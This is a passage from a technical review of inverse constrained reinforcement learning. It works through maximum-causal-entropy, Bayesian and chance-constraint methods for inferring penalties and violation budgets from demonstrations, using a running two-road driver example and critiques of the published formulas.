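Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·φ(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state. This is the Bellman equation, the standard recursion for the value of an action, except that the penalty is subtracted from the reward and V is a soft maximum. Random outcomes enter only through the plain average E[V(s′)], so the agent gets no bonus for uncertain outcomes and can't choose which one occurs. With a fixed number of steps, the calculation runs backwards from the last one. Without a last step, it repeats until the values settle, which they do if γ is below 1.

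### The two roads with a random chooser

Return to the driver with two roads. With cost as the only feature, the fast road is worth 10 − λ and the slow road 6. If p is the probability of taking it, the policy gives

p / (1 − p) = exp((4 − λ)/η)

With no penalty and a temperature of 1, the driver would take the fast road on 98% of days. Matching the observed 30% requires the right-hand side to equal 3/7, so λ = 4 + ln(7/3), or about 4.85.

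In the CMDP, λ was exactly 4 and the budget explained the 30%. This model has no budget. The slow road is better by 0.85, and the driver still picks the worse road on 30% of days because the choice is partly random. Both models fit the recordings perfectly, but they would predict different behavior if the rewards changed.

The inferred penalty λ depends on the assumed temperature η, since λ = 4 + 0.85η. It is 4.08 at a temperature of 0.1 and 5.69 at a temperature of 2. For a driver who takes the fast road on 70% of days, λ = 4 − 0.85η. This reaches zero at a temperature of about 4.7, where no penalty is needed to explain that driver's behaviour.

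If the analyst gives the fast road a cost of 2 instead of 1, the fitted λ halves to 2.42 and every prediction stays the same. These methods recover the product λc, in units of reward, but do not determine λ and c separately.

### Matching the demonstrators' average

*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) builds a constraint-learning method, MCE-ICRL, on this policy. A later journal version has the same title and largely the same experiments. Given the reward function and the demonstrations, the method looks for a policy that maximises reward plus entropy while matching the demonstrators' average features. It outputs λ·φ, which the papers call the cost function and which is the product λc in the notation used here.

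Write Φ_E for the demonstrators' average cumulative features and Φ_π for the learner's. Each round first trains the policy for the current weights and then updates every weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + step × (Φ_π − Φ_E + α))

The papers call the setting α the budget. When α is zero, the penalty λ on the fast road goes up if the learner drives there more often than the demonstrators do, and goes down, though never below zero, if the learner drives there less often. In the driver example, λ starts at 0 and the step size is 1. The learner's share of fast-road driving is initially 0.98 and the demonstrator's is 0.30, so the first update raises λ to 0.68. The penalty stops changing at λ = 4.85, where the two shares are equal.

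The demonstrators' average cost, Φ_E, therefore takes the place of β in a CMDP. This is an advantage over the alternating method, because nobody has to supply a budget. But if the demonstrators' budget isn't active, their average is below the largest cost they would tolerate, and α isn't used in estimating it.

What α does is less clear than it should be, because the papers' formulas disagree. The 2023 preprint states the matching condition as Φ_E − Φ_π ≤ α, so the learner may fall at most α below the demonstrators. The journal version replaces this with |Φ_E − Φ_π| ≤ α, a limit in both directions. Both versions then use the same Lagrangian:

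E[R(τ)] + ηH(π) + λ·(Φ_E − Φ_π − α), with λ ≥ 0

In a maximisation, a non-negative multiplier pushes the expression in the brackets up towards zero or beyond. This Lagrangian therefore enforces Φ_π ≤ Φ_E − α, which has the opposite sign to the preprint's condition. It doesn't match the journal version's condition either, because a two-sided limit would need a second set of multipliers. The update rule follows the Lagrangian in both versions.

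A positive α thus makes the learner stricter than the demonstrators. With α = 0.1, the driver's imitator would end up taking the fast road 20% of the time, with λ = 5.39. The conclusion of the journal version suggests that a larger α might help with imperfect demonstrations, but under the printed rule it would make the results worse. To allow the learner an extra 0.1, the rule would have to subtract α. The imitator would then take the fast road 40% of the time, with λ = 4.41.

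None of this affected the published results, because α was zero in every experiment. With α at zero, the learner matches the demonstrators' average cost, so if they take the fast road on 30% of days, the learner will too. Baert and colleagues describe this setting as a hard constraint, which is right for a CMDP with a budget of zero but not here. Here the constraint is hard only if the demonstrators never incur the cost, and then no finite λ is large enough to match them exactly. At temperature 1, λ must be 8.6 to reduce the driver's use of the fast road to 1% of days, and 10.9 to reduce it to 0.1%. In practice, training stops at some point and leaves a large penalty.

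Gleave and Toyer interpret the same update differently. When the reward is linear in its weights, matching average features is equivalent to maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. For the driver, the likelihood of 30 fast days in 100 is highest when the model's share is 30%, so both approaches give 4.85. The equivalence is exact with unlimited data but only approximate with a finite set of recordings from a random environment, because the recorded outcomes won't occur in exactly the proportions that the transition probabilities imply.

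### Convergence and learned features

The convergence proof covers small, discrete problems with fixed features, and has three parts. For fixed λ, the policy step alternates between computing the current policy's values and shifting the policy towards actions with higher values. A shift never lowers the values, and they can't rise without limit, so the policy converges to the best one.

The second part concerns λ. For any one policy, the Lagrangian is linear in λ, so its maximum over policies is convex in λ. (The journal version's appendix says "concave", which must be a slip, since minimising over λ needs convexity.) Gradient descent therefore can't get stuck in a false minimum. The third part is a standard result on two-timescale algorithms, which allows the two steps to alternate as long as the policy adapts much faster than λ.

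This arrangement made the policy swing between pure choices in the simulated two-action CMDP. Without entropy, the driver's best response jumps from always fast to always slow as λ passes 4, whereas at temperature 1 the share of fast driving falls smoothly, so small changes in λ produce small changes in behaviour. This effect weakens as the temperature drops. At η = 0.0001, a typical temperature in the experiments, the share would fall from 70% to 30% as λ rose by only 0.00017. How much this matters depends on the scale of the rewards, but Baert and colleagues warn that the method is sensitive to the starting values of λ and to the learning rates.

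For larger tasks, the method replaces the fixed features with a neural network whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. The network first learns to compress and reconstruct steps from both the demonstrations and a policy trained without costs. Each round of the main training then adjusts the network together with λ, raising its outputs for what the learner does too often and lowering them for what the demonstrators do. The convexity argument no longer applies, because the penalty multiplies λ by the network's outputs and both now change during training.

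Learned features also make the matched average harder to interpret. The average of a fixed feature such as "took the fast road" depends only on how the demonstrators drove, but the average of a learned feature also depends on the network's current weights. Because the network's outputs are never exactly zero, even a demonstrator who broke no rule would have a positive average.

Liu and colleagues restate the method so that φ is the probability that an action is allowed and the cost is −log φ. An action that is certainly allowed therefore has zero cost, and a forbidden one has infinite cost. Their version begins with an explicit limit on the expected cost, but the formula that updates the cost function does not include this limit and again compares the demonstrators' average with the learner's.

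### Tests on robots and in traffic

The 2023 experiments used a gridworld, five simulated robots and a highway task built from the HighD traffic recordings. Baert and colleagues generated the demonstrations with agents trained on the true constraints, and gave the method 10 to 50 trajectories per task. They measured total reward and the violation rate, which is the fraction of time steps in which the agent broke at least one constraint. They stopped each evaluation run at its first violation, so the rates can't be converted into average cumulative costs.

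The table gives the robot results. Rewards are for a temperature of 0.0001, the setting used in the main comparison, with standard errors over ten training runs.

| Robot | Reward | Violations, η = 0.00001 | η = 0.0001 | η = 0.001 | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 7,338 ± 211 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,085 ± 565 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.024 |
| Swimmer | 257 ± 44 | 0.33 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
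| Walker | 1,858 ± 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inverted pendulum | 26 ± 3 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

At the best temperature, the learned policies followed the rules almost entirely on four of the five robots. But for the swimmer, dividing the temperature η by ten raised the violation rate from 0.2% to 33%, and multiplying it by ten raised the rate to 12%. Baert and colleagues attribute the failures at low temperatures to overfitting the demonstrations and those at high temperatures to excess randomness, and they recommend tuning η for each task. That is possible in a simulator that reports violations, but someone with recordings of real drivers and no list of the true rules would have little basis for choosing η.

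Pre-training the features reduced violations from 22% to 0.2% for the swimmer and from 23% to 11% for the pendulum. Average reward rose for all five robots, and the papers report the gain as significant, but it was more than twice its standard error only for the walker.

The competing methods included two based on non-causal entropy and one that trains a classifier to tell the learner's steps from the demonstrators' and turns its output into a penalty. MCE-ICRL earned more reward with fewer violations than these methods on the half-cheetah, walker and pendulum, and did about as well on the ant. On the swimmer, it had the fewest violations, but the classifier method earned more reward.

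The robot environments are deterministic, so causal and non-causal entropy coincide there, and the gains must come from something else, perhaps the learned features or the tuning. The gridworld is a better test of the theory because moves in it can fail. With a probability of up to 0.5, the agent went to a random neighbouring cell regardless of the move it chose. As this probability increased, MCE-ICRL lost a little reward and violated the constraints slightly more, while the non-causal methods got much worse. In the journal version, another method, which searches for constraints with integer programming, recovered the true constraints every time when moves never failed, but became unreliable when they did.

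Other cars also make the highway task unpredictable, and MCE-ICRL outperformed the other methods there by a wide margin. The benchmark's designers had arbitrarily chosen the constraints, a minimum distance and a maximum speed. Some recorded scenes began with the car already violating them, so even an agent trained on the true constraints could not avoid all violations.

The last test used the cost function learned from the ant to train two other agents, an ant with two disabled legs and a point robot rewarded for circling counterclockwise. These agents did slightly better than agents trained with the costs from one of the non-causal methods, and much better than those trained with the other two sets of costs. This is good evidence that the method had learned something about the environment and not just about the ant's gait.

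All of these demonstrators were meant to obey hard constraints. Baert and colleagues say the method supports soft constraints in theory but leave testing them to future work. It is still an open question whether MCE-ICRL would recover a sensible λc from agents that use a positive violation budget, although the derivation gives some reason to think it would.

### Learning a penalty and no budget

*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) and *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) present a closely related method called MESC-IRL. Both papers use "soft constraints" to mean penalties. Their example is a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency because getting there is worth more than the penalty. Both papers define a CMDP with a budget,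 but they then drop the budget and have the agent keep its total penalty low.

The method starts from a known reward and subtracts an unknown one, which the papers call the residual reward. The residual reward is λc, written as a weighted sum of features. The gradient for its weights is the model's average features minus the demonstrators', as in MCE-ICRL with α = 0. Because the known reward stays fixed during learning, the learned penalty is in the same units as that reward. For the driver, MESC-IRL would return a penalty of 4.85 on the fast road.

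That figure assumes a temperature of 1, because MESC-IRL makes probabilities proportional to the exponential of the reward. A driver with a temperature of 0.1 and a true penalty of 4.08 would also take the fast road on 30% of days, so MESC-IRL would overstate that driver's penalty by about 0.76.

The method may also not be fully causal. It is presented as an adaptation of maximum causal entropy, but the printed trajectory formula multiplies in the transition probabilities, a shortcut that Gleave and Toyer warn against. This probably makes little difference in the papers' own tests, where moves fail at most 10% of the time.

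The tests used nine-by-nine grids. Each straight move subtracted 4 from the reward, each diagonal move subtracted about 5.7, and reaching the goal added 10. The penalty for certain cells, colours and moves was always 50. An agent would rather make 12 extra straight moves than incur one penalty, so on a grid this small the penalties usually work much like prohibitions. Penalties of 5 or 10 would have made a more revealing test, because an agent might sometimes choose to incur them.

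To compare the method with one that looks for forbidden states, Glazier and colleagues turn each penalty into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(penalty − σ)/σ))

Here σ is a pooled standard deviation of the rewards with and without the learned penalties. The papers treat the score as the probability that a constraint exists, but this is a loose use of "probability", since a penalty of zero scores 0.27. A penalty of σ scores 0.5, and one of 2σ scores 0.73.

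On a single grid with hard constraints and no failed moves, the researchers counted everything that scored at least 0.6 as forbidden. With ten sets of 100 demonstrations, MESC-IRL reproduced the demonstrators' behaviour about as well as Scobee and Sastry's 2020 method for hard constraints. The 2021 paper reports an advantage with few demonstrations.

The soft-constraint tests used random grids with six penalised, six blue and six green cells. An unpenalised item counted as a false positive if its score exceeded the true score by more than a chosen margin. With a margin of 0.2, the method almost never added a penalty that wasn't there, and false positives became rarer with more demonstrations. But widening the margin can only lower the number of false positives, and the researchers picked 0.2 because it gave the best result.

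The 2021 paper also counted the penalties that the method missed, and found few. The 2022 paper drops this measure as misleading, because if no reasonable path goes near a penalised cell, the demonstrations hold no information about it, and a method that looks for the smallest explanation will leave it out. This is a fair reason not to blame the method, but the missed penalties could still matter to an agent that later starts somewhere else.

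Glazier and colleagues tested something close to this. They learned penalties from 50 demonstrations on one grid, then moved the start, the goal, the colours and the penalised cells. Across 50 new grids, with 50 new demonstrations on each, a learner that started with the old penalties learned faster and earned more reward than one that started with none. The penalties on colours and moves carried over, and the new demonstrations could correct the rest.

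### Trading reward against the penalty

A learned penalty already contains a trade-off, since an agent that maximises r − λc will break a rule when the reward is large enough. The 2021 paper adds a second trade-off by computing one policy for the original reward and another for the reward minus the learned penalties, then combining them at every step.

It compares three ways of doing this. A greedy rule takes whichever action has the highest value under either policy. A weighted average mixes the two policies' probabilities, with weights that sum to one. The third, multi-alternative decision field theory, is a psychological model of choice in which the agent attends at each moment to either the reward or the constraints, picked at random with the same weights as probabilities. The agent compares each action with the others on that criterion, adds the result to a running preference for that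 action, and eventually picks the action with the strongest preference.

The psychological model can produce patterns that a weighted average of the two policies cannot, such as the compromise effect, where people often favour the middle option. Suppose the reward policy gives three actions probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the constrained policy gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Any weighted average gives the middle action a probability of exactly 1/3, so one of the others is always at least as likely.

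The researchers generated 100 random grids, learned penalties from 200 demonstrations on each, and varied the weight on the reward policy from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The psychological model reached the goal in fewer steps than the weighted average, with lower penalties and fewer broken constraints. An optimal planner produced the demonstrations and no people took part, so any evidence that the trade-offs are human-like has to come from the earlier research behind the psychological model. Both ways of mixing the policies produced behavior most like the demonstrations when nearly all the weight was on the constrained policy, which makes sense if the learned penalty already captured the demonstrators' trade-off.

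The weights also change the average cost, regardless of what the demonstrator would tolerate. For the driver at temperature 1, the reward policy takes the fast road on 98% of days and the penalised policy on 30%, so an equal mixture takes it on 64%. To keep the mixture within a budget of 0.4, an analyst would have to know the budget already and put about 15% of the weight on the reward policy.

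## Bayesian methods: distributions over costs, penalties and budgets

Maximum-causal-entropy methods return a single penalty, however few recordings they have. At temperature 1, they estimate λ = 4.85 both for a driver who takes the fast road on 3 days out of 10 and for one who takes it on 30 days out of 100, although ten days are much weaker evidence. Bayesian methods show how strong the evidence is by giving every candidate answer a probability. They start with a prior, the probabilities before seeing any data, and multiply each one by the likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded behaviour if that candidate were correct. The results, scaled to sum to one, form the posterior. With a flat prior on λ, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.74 after the 10 days and 0.22 after the 100.

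A posterior can also change what an agent should do. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that the fast road carries no penalty and a 40% chance that it carries a penalty of 15. The average penalty is 6, which is more than the fast road's advantage of 4, so the slow road is the better choice. An agent that relied only on the most probable penalty, which is zero, would take the fast road. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) credits Ramachandran and Amir (2007) with the general result that optimising for the posterior mean of the reward minimises the expected loss. This works because a policy's expected reward is linear in the reward function.

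### Forbidden states and a shared penalty

*Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) applied this approach to constraints with a method called BICRL. Liu and colleagues describe BICRL as mainly for tasks with a limited number of discrete states. Each candidate answer combines a list that marks every state as forbidden (1) or allowed (0) with a penalty λ that applies to all the forbidden states.

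For each candidate, the algorithm computes the softmax policy of the maximum-causal-entropy model with the penalties included, then multiplies the probabilities that policy gives to the recorded choices. The full probability of a trajectory also includes the start and transition probabilities, but these are the same for every candidate and cancel out. Each remaining factor comes from one recorded choice, so BICRL can learn from partial trajectories and even from unconnected state-action pairs, which Papadimitriou and colleagues list as one of its main advantages.

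The finite penalty matters most for demonstrators who accept some violations. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which presents Scobee and Sastry's method for hard constraints, also starts from Bayes' rule. With a uniform prior, the most probable constraints are the ones that make the demonstrations most likely. But a forbidden action has probability zero, so the method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it.

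Suppose the driver takes the fast road once in 100 days. A ban on the fast road then has a likelihood of exactly zero. If the only alternative is no restriction, inference must select it, even though an unrestricted driver at temperature 1 would produce 99 slow trips with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷³. The single fast trip does not rule out a large penalty, however. A penalty of 10 gives the fast road a probability of 0.25% each day, which makes the record about half as likely as it is under the best-fitting penalty of 8.6.

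Liu and colleagues' formula for Q would bring the problem back. It adds λ log 1 for an allowed action and λ log 0 for a forbidden one, and λ log 0 is minus infinity for any positive λ. This is probably a mistake, because it is hard to reconcile with their description of λ as a penalty that the method estimates. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists BICRL as a method for hard constraints. That fits BICRL's output, which is a list of forbidden states, but a finite penalty on those states still allows violations.

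### How the sampler works

A nine-by-nine grid has 2⁸¹ possible lists of forbidden states, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴, which is too many to compute the posterior for each. BICRL instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits lists in proportion to their posterior probability.

*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) describes a sampler of this kind for a later method, PBICRL. It gives each feature, such as being inside a certain region, its own indicator and penalty. At each iteration, the sampler picks a feature at random and either flips its indicator or adds normally distributed noise to its penalty. A setting controls how often it does each, so that at 2 they alternate and at 5 there are four flips for every change of penalty. The sampler accepts the new candidate if it makes the data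 more likely, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one.

For the driver with 30 fast trips in 100, the sampler might start at λ = 4. A proposal of 5 fits the data better, so the sampler accepts it. From 5, it would accept a proposal of 5.5 about 2% of the time. It would almost never switch the indicator off, because without a penalty the model predicts 98 fast trips.

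The sampler compares only likelihoods, which amounts to a flat prior. While a feature's indicator is off, its penalty does not affect the likelihood, so the sampler accepts every change to the penalty, which can drift without limit. This may do little harm in PBICRL, which returns the most probable candidate, but an analyst who wanted an average penalty would need to bound the penalty's range.

BICRL can return either the most probable candidate or the posterior mean. The posterior mean of a state's indicator is the probability that the state is forbidden. For decisions, the useful quantity is the posterior mean of the product of the indicator and the penalty, since this is the penalty the agent expects to incur.

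Liu and colleagues also describe BICRL as a series of runs in which each posterior becomes the next prior. This is correct if every run brings new demonstrations, but their formula uses the same demonstrations each time. Five runs over the driver's 100 days would make the posterior as narrow as 500 days of observation would. The passage may be a loose description of the sampler's successive steps.

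Papadimitriou and colleagues report that BICRL inferred constraints more accurately than earlier methods and so led to safer policies. They also propose a hierarchical version, which saves computation by inferring constraints in separate parts of the environment and combining them. One use they suggest for the posterior is active learning, where the learner requests demonstrations in the places where it is most uncertain.

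### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Changing one indicator can change the best action everywhere, so BICRL has to compute new values for each candidate. PBICRL avoids this by asking a person to rank the demonstrations. Its likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choices:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = exp(u₁/η) / (exp(u₁/η) + exp(u₂/η))

Here u is a trajectory's average reward per step after penalties. Computing it takes only simple arithmetic and doesn't require a new policy. Averaging makes trajectories of different lengths comparable, but one violation lowers the average only a tenth as much in a trajectory that is ten times as long.

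The person sorts whole trajectories into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and every trajectory in a better group is treated as preferred to every trajectory in a worse one. Three groups of 60 trajectories produce 10,800 comparisons.

Rankings give the order of the groups but not the distances between them, so a slightly bad region and a disastrous one may end up with similar penalties. To address this, Papadimitriou and Brown subtract a margin from the better trajectory's score, u₁/η. If the better trajectory leads by 3, the model without a margin gives the ranking a probability of 95%, which a larger difference in penalties could raise only slightly. With a margin of 2.9, the probability falls to 52%, and a larger difference would raise it much more.

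To set the margins, the person gives the rough relative sizes of the gaps, for example that the gap between bad and very bad is four times the gap between good and bad. The researchers then tried several sets of margins and kept the one that best reproduced this ratio.

The 2024 experiments began with a simulated point moving towards a goal past two regions with penalties of 10 and 100, with 60 trajectories in each of the three groups. Even without margins, PBICRL identified the two penalised features, while an otherwise similar method without indicators also gave weight to features that should have had none. Adding margins brought the estimated penalties closer to the true values. The researchers also tested margins on a simulated robot arm with penalties of 20 and 100. In both tasks they took the ratios from the true rewards, so the tests don't show how well the method would work with a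 person's rough guess.

Two further experiments compared PBICRL with the fixed-budget method of Gaurav and colleagues. A half-cheetah robot received a penalty of 50 at every position beyond 8, and an ant robot received a penalty of 100 at every position beyond 10. The methods had to find where each penalty began. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Robot | Method | Squared error of the boundary | Running time |
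|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | Gaurav and colleagues | 69.74 ± 0.40 | 5.7 hours |
| Half-cheetah | PBICRL | 0.073 ± 0.12 | 55 minutes |
| Ant | Gaurav and colleagues | 103.37 ± 0.21 | 6.3 hours |
| Ant | PBICRL | 0.20 ± 0.29 | 53 minutes |

The square roots of the larger errors are 8.4 and 10.2, so the fixed-budget method put both boundaries roughly where the robots started. PBICRL was typically off by less than half a unit. But the two methods received different information. PBICRL had 100 good trajectories and 100 labelled as bad, while the other method had 200 good ones, some of which crossed the boundary. The result is better evidence for the value of labels than for the Bayesian part of the method.

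Papadimitriou and Brown use "soft" to mean that each violation of a constraint has a penalty. They take the idea from the Lagrangian of a CMDP, which they write with a budget of zero. Rankings of single trajectories are not a natural source of information about a budget in any case. With λ at 4, as in the CMDP, the driver would rank a fast trip and a slow trip as equal whether the budget was 0.3 or 0.6.

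### Approximate posteriors and confidence levels

A random walk over lists of states doesn't extend well to continuous tasks, which have infinitely many states. Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation over a convenient family of distributions, to find the member closest to the true posterior.

VICRL, the variational method that Liu and colleagues describe, infers a feasibility φ(s, a), a number between 0 and 1 for how far action a should be allowed in state s. The cost is 1 − φ. A neural network outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution (unrelated to the budget β) for φ. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both have a mean of 0.9, and so an average cost of 0.1, but their standard deviations are 0.09 and 0.03. Training maximises the expected log-likelihood of the demonstrations minus a measure of how far the distribution has moved from the prior. This second term discourages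 inferring constraints without good evidence and regularises the spread of the distribution.

Subramanian and colleagues object that methods like this learn a distribution and then use only its mean. The mean may be the same after ten demonstrations as after a thousand, and it may be less strict than the true constraint. Their method, CA-ICRL, lets the user choose a confidence level q and uses a cautious estimate of φ instead of the mean.

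CA-ICRL explains φ(τ) as the fraction of people who would judge a trajectory safe. It learns a Beta distribution over this fraction and takes the 1 − q quantile, φ*(τ), so that the true fraction is at least φ*(τ) with probability q. At 80% confidence, Beta(9, 1) gives φ* = 0.84 and Beta(90, 10) gives about 0.88, so the constraint can be looser at the same confidence when there is more evidence.

The neural network gets its evidence by comparing a new trajectory with each demonstration, and it treats every demonstration as feasible. This is a serious limitation for inferring a budget, because the driver's 30 fast trips would count as evidence that fast trips are allowed, and more days of recordings would strengthen that conclusion.

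CA-ICRL takes the budget, its cost threshold, as given, so the confidence level does not apply to it, and a confidence level of 90% would not reveal that an analyst had chosen the wrong threshold. Subramanian and colleagues explain that such methods usually set the threshold slightly above zero because the network's outputs never reach exactly 0 or 1. The policy step then maximises reward plus entropy within that threshold. As printed, the algorithm keeps the expected *feasibility* below the threshold, which would favour unsafe trajectories, so the intended limit must be on 1 − φ*.

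The quantile is meant to guarantee that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one with probability q. This guarantee depends on the network's Beta distributions being accurate, and it applies to each trajectory separately, which is weaker than covering all trajectories at once. It also covers only the constraint, not the agent's behaviour, and Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee a policy that never violates the true constraints.

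The CA-ICRL experiments used five simulated robots with random noise in their movements and two highway tasks built from the HighD recordings. At 70% confidence, the violation rate fell below 30% for every robot except the pendulum, and CA-ICRL generally earned more reward than four other methods, including VICRL. On the walker robot at 80% confidence, the violation rate fell below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations. Raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% in steps reduced both violations and reward.

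Subramanian and colleagues treat these violation rates as confirmation of the confidence level, but a constraint could be too loose and still produce few violations if the agent had little reason to go near the limit. A direct test would learn the constraint from many separate sets of demonstrations and count how often it was strict enough. Their calibration test, which comes closer to this, used 500 trajectories, half of them feasible. The predicted probabilities were more accurate than VICRL's for four robots and about as accurate for the pendulum.

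In the robot experiments, the researchers kept only demonstrations without violations, so these experiments provide little evidence about demonstrators who use a violation budget. The method is also slow. A robot experiment took 80 hours on average and a highway experiment took 95, on a machine with two high-end graphics processors.

### A posterior over the budget

None of these methods treats the budget as an unknown, but Bayes' rule works just as well for a budget. The calculation for the driver with two roads is simple enough to do by hand.

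If the driver solves the CMDP and a fast trip costs 1, any budget below 1 equals p, the driver's long-run share of fast trips. If each day's choice is also independent, the likelihood of 30 fast trips in 100 is proportional to p³⁰(1 − p)⁷⁰. With a uniform prior on p between 0 and 1, the posterior is Beta(31, 71), with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of about 0.045. The budget is between 0.22 and 0.40 with 95% probability.

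An agent that took the fast road on 30% of days would have a nearly even chance of exceeding the driver's real budget. The posterior mean is a good guide for a penalty, where errors in both directions average out, but it is less suitable for a limit if going over is worse than staying under. To stay within the budget with 90% confidence, the agent would have to use the posterior's 10% quantile, about 25% of days, which would reduce its reward by about 0.2 per day.

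When the budget is slack, the posterior gives only a lower bound. If the driver took the fast road on all 100 days and the prior were uniform between 0 and 10, nearly all of the posterior would lie above 1, and it would be flat from there to 10.

Suppose that the cost of a fast trip, k, is also unknown and could be anything from 1 to 10. The driver's share of fast trips is then β/k, and the data determine only this ratio. The analyst can still predict how often the driver will take the fast road, but the estimate of the budget depends heavily on the prior. The table shows the posterior for β after the same 30 fast trips in 100, under three priors that sound reasonable.

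| Prior | Mean of β | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| k uniform, share uniform | 1.67 | 0.84 |
| log k uniform, share uniform | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| k uniform, β uniform from 0 to 10 | 2.04 | 0.77 |

With either of the first two priors, the posterior for k is the same as the prior. With the third, the mean of k rises from 5.5 to 6.7. The driver sometimes takes the slow road, so the budget must be smaller than the cost of one fast trip, and under the third prior this is more likely when the cost is high. One day of each kind is enough to establish that the budget is below this cost, and further days add nothing about k. With 3,000 fast trips in 10,000 days, the standard deviation of the share falls from 0.045 to 0.005, but under the first prior the standard deviation of the budget falls only from 0.84 to 0.78.

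## Limits on how often the budget is exceeded

Even with a precise estimate of an average budget, we can't tell much about how high the cost of a single trip can get. Suppose two vans each make ten trips. The first has a cost of 2 on every trip. The second has a cost of 0 on eight trips and 10 on the other two. Both average 2, but if the limit is 3 per trip, the first van never exceeds it and the second exceeds it on 20% of its trips.

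A chance constraint, P(C(τ) ≤ β) ≥ δ, limits the share of trajectories that exceed the budget β to at most 1 − δ. With β = 3 and δ = 0.9, at most 10% of a van's trajectories may exceed the budget, so the first van passes and the second fails.

Chance constraints are harder to work with than expected ones. Take a driver who has two days, a cost of 1 for each fast trip, and a limit of 1 on the total. Driving fast only on Monday or only on Tuesday always respects the limit. A driver who tosses a fair coin each morning has an occupancy measure halfway between those two, but exceeds the limit a quarter of the time. With an expected constraint, an occupancy measure halfway between two permitted ones is always permitted. A driver who tosses a coin on Monday, remembers that day's cost, and makes the opposite choice on Tuesday has the same occupancy measure as the daily coin-tosser but never exceeds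 the limit.

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, provide that memory by tracking the remaining budget. They can then calculate the probability of a violation from a given state and remaining budget using the probabilities one step later, working backwards from the end. They round the budget down and the costs up so that any rounding error overstates the probability of a violation. Their method assumes the costs are known, but an inverse method has to solve a problem of this kind in every round.

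### From an expected cost to a probability

One way around the difficulty is to find an expected constraint strict enough to guarantee the chance constraint. Gaurav proves that, if costs are never negative,

E[C(τ)] ≤ β(1 − δ) implies P(C(τ) ≤ β) ≥ δ

The proof is short. Trajectories over the limit cost more than β each, and the rest cost at least zero, so the expected cost is at least β times the share over the limit. That share is therefore at most E[C(τ)]/β, which is at most 1 − δ. (The thesis credits Chebyshev's inequality, but this is usually called Markov's inequality.)

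The thesis treats the condition on negative costs as harmless, because adding a constant to every cost and a matching amount to β leaves the chance constraint unchanged. But this shift tightens the converted budget. If it adds K to every trajectory's total cost, the requirement in the original units becomes E[C(τ)] ≤ β(1 − δ) − Kδ.

In Gaurav's worked example, β = 0.99 and δ = 0.6, so the converted budget is 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396. No higher budget would work for all cost distributions. If slightly more than 40% of trajectories have a cost just over 0.99 and the rest have zero cost, the average cost is barely above 0.396, but the chance constraint is violated.

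Trajectories can satisfy the chance constraint even when their average cost exceeds the converted budget. If every trajectory has a cost of 0.9, all are within the limit, but the average is more than twice the converted budget. If 60% have a cost of 0 and 40% have a cost of 10, the chance constraint still holds and the average is 4. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a suitable limit on expected cost can guarantee that a robot stays in a safe region with a given probability, but that the two requirements are not equivalent.

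An analyst could therefore give the fixed-budget method β(1 − δ) as its budget and get a chance constraint with no other change. Gaurav tests this on a gridworld where some starting squares are costly. Each costly square costs 1, so a trip that starts on one immediately breaks the limit of 0.99. Suppose 30% of trips start on costly squares and each incurs a cost of 2 before getting out. The chance constraint holds, since 70% of trips stay within the limit, but the average cost is at least 0.6 under any policy. The true cost function would put the demonstrator over the budget of 0.396, so the cost step can't choose it. The cost step would have to set the cost of those starting squares at about two thirds of its true value.

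A small budget is a problem even without the overlap, because the cost network's outputs never reach exactly zero. Over a 50-step trip, an output of 0.008 at every step uses up the whole budget of 0.396. In five training runs on the overlapping gridworld, the fixed-budget method had difficulty recovering the costly region, while a method that learns the chance constraint directly recovered it. Gaurav presents these results as maps, without error figures.

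### Learning the chance constraint directly

The direct method, inverse probabilistic constraint learning (IPCL), keeps the alternation of the fixed-budget method but replaces average costs with probabilities. The policy step solves

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to P(C(τ) ≤ β) ≥ δ under π

and adds the answer to the set Π. The cost step then solves

maximise, over all cost functions c, the smallest P(C(τ) > β) among the policies in Π, subject to P(C(τ) ≤ β) ≥ δ under π_E

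For the driver with two roads, let the limit be 0.3 per day and δ be 0.7. With all costs at zero, the policy step returns a policy that takes the fast road every day. The cost step then raises the fast road's cost above 0.3. That policy now exceeds the limit every day, while the driver exceeds it on 30% of days, the most allowed. The cost step can't also raise the slow road's cost above 0.3, because the driver would then exceed the limit every day. The next policy step returns a policy that takes the fast road on 30% of days, which matches the driver.

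The analyst has to supply both β and δ, and a mistake in δ is harder to compensate for. Costs can be rescaled to suit almost any β, but δ is a probability, so rescaling the costs can't make up for a wrong δ. Suppose the analyst assumes this driver is more careful than they are and sets δ to 0.8. The cost step can then put the driver over the limit on at most 20% of days, so it can't forbid either road, and the method predicts that the driver will recklessly take the fast road every day.

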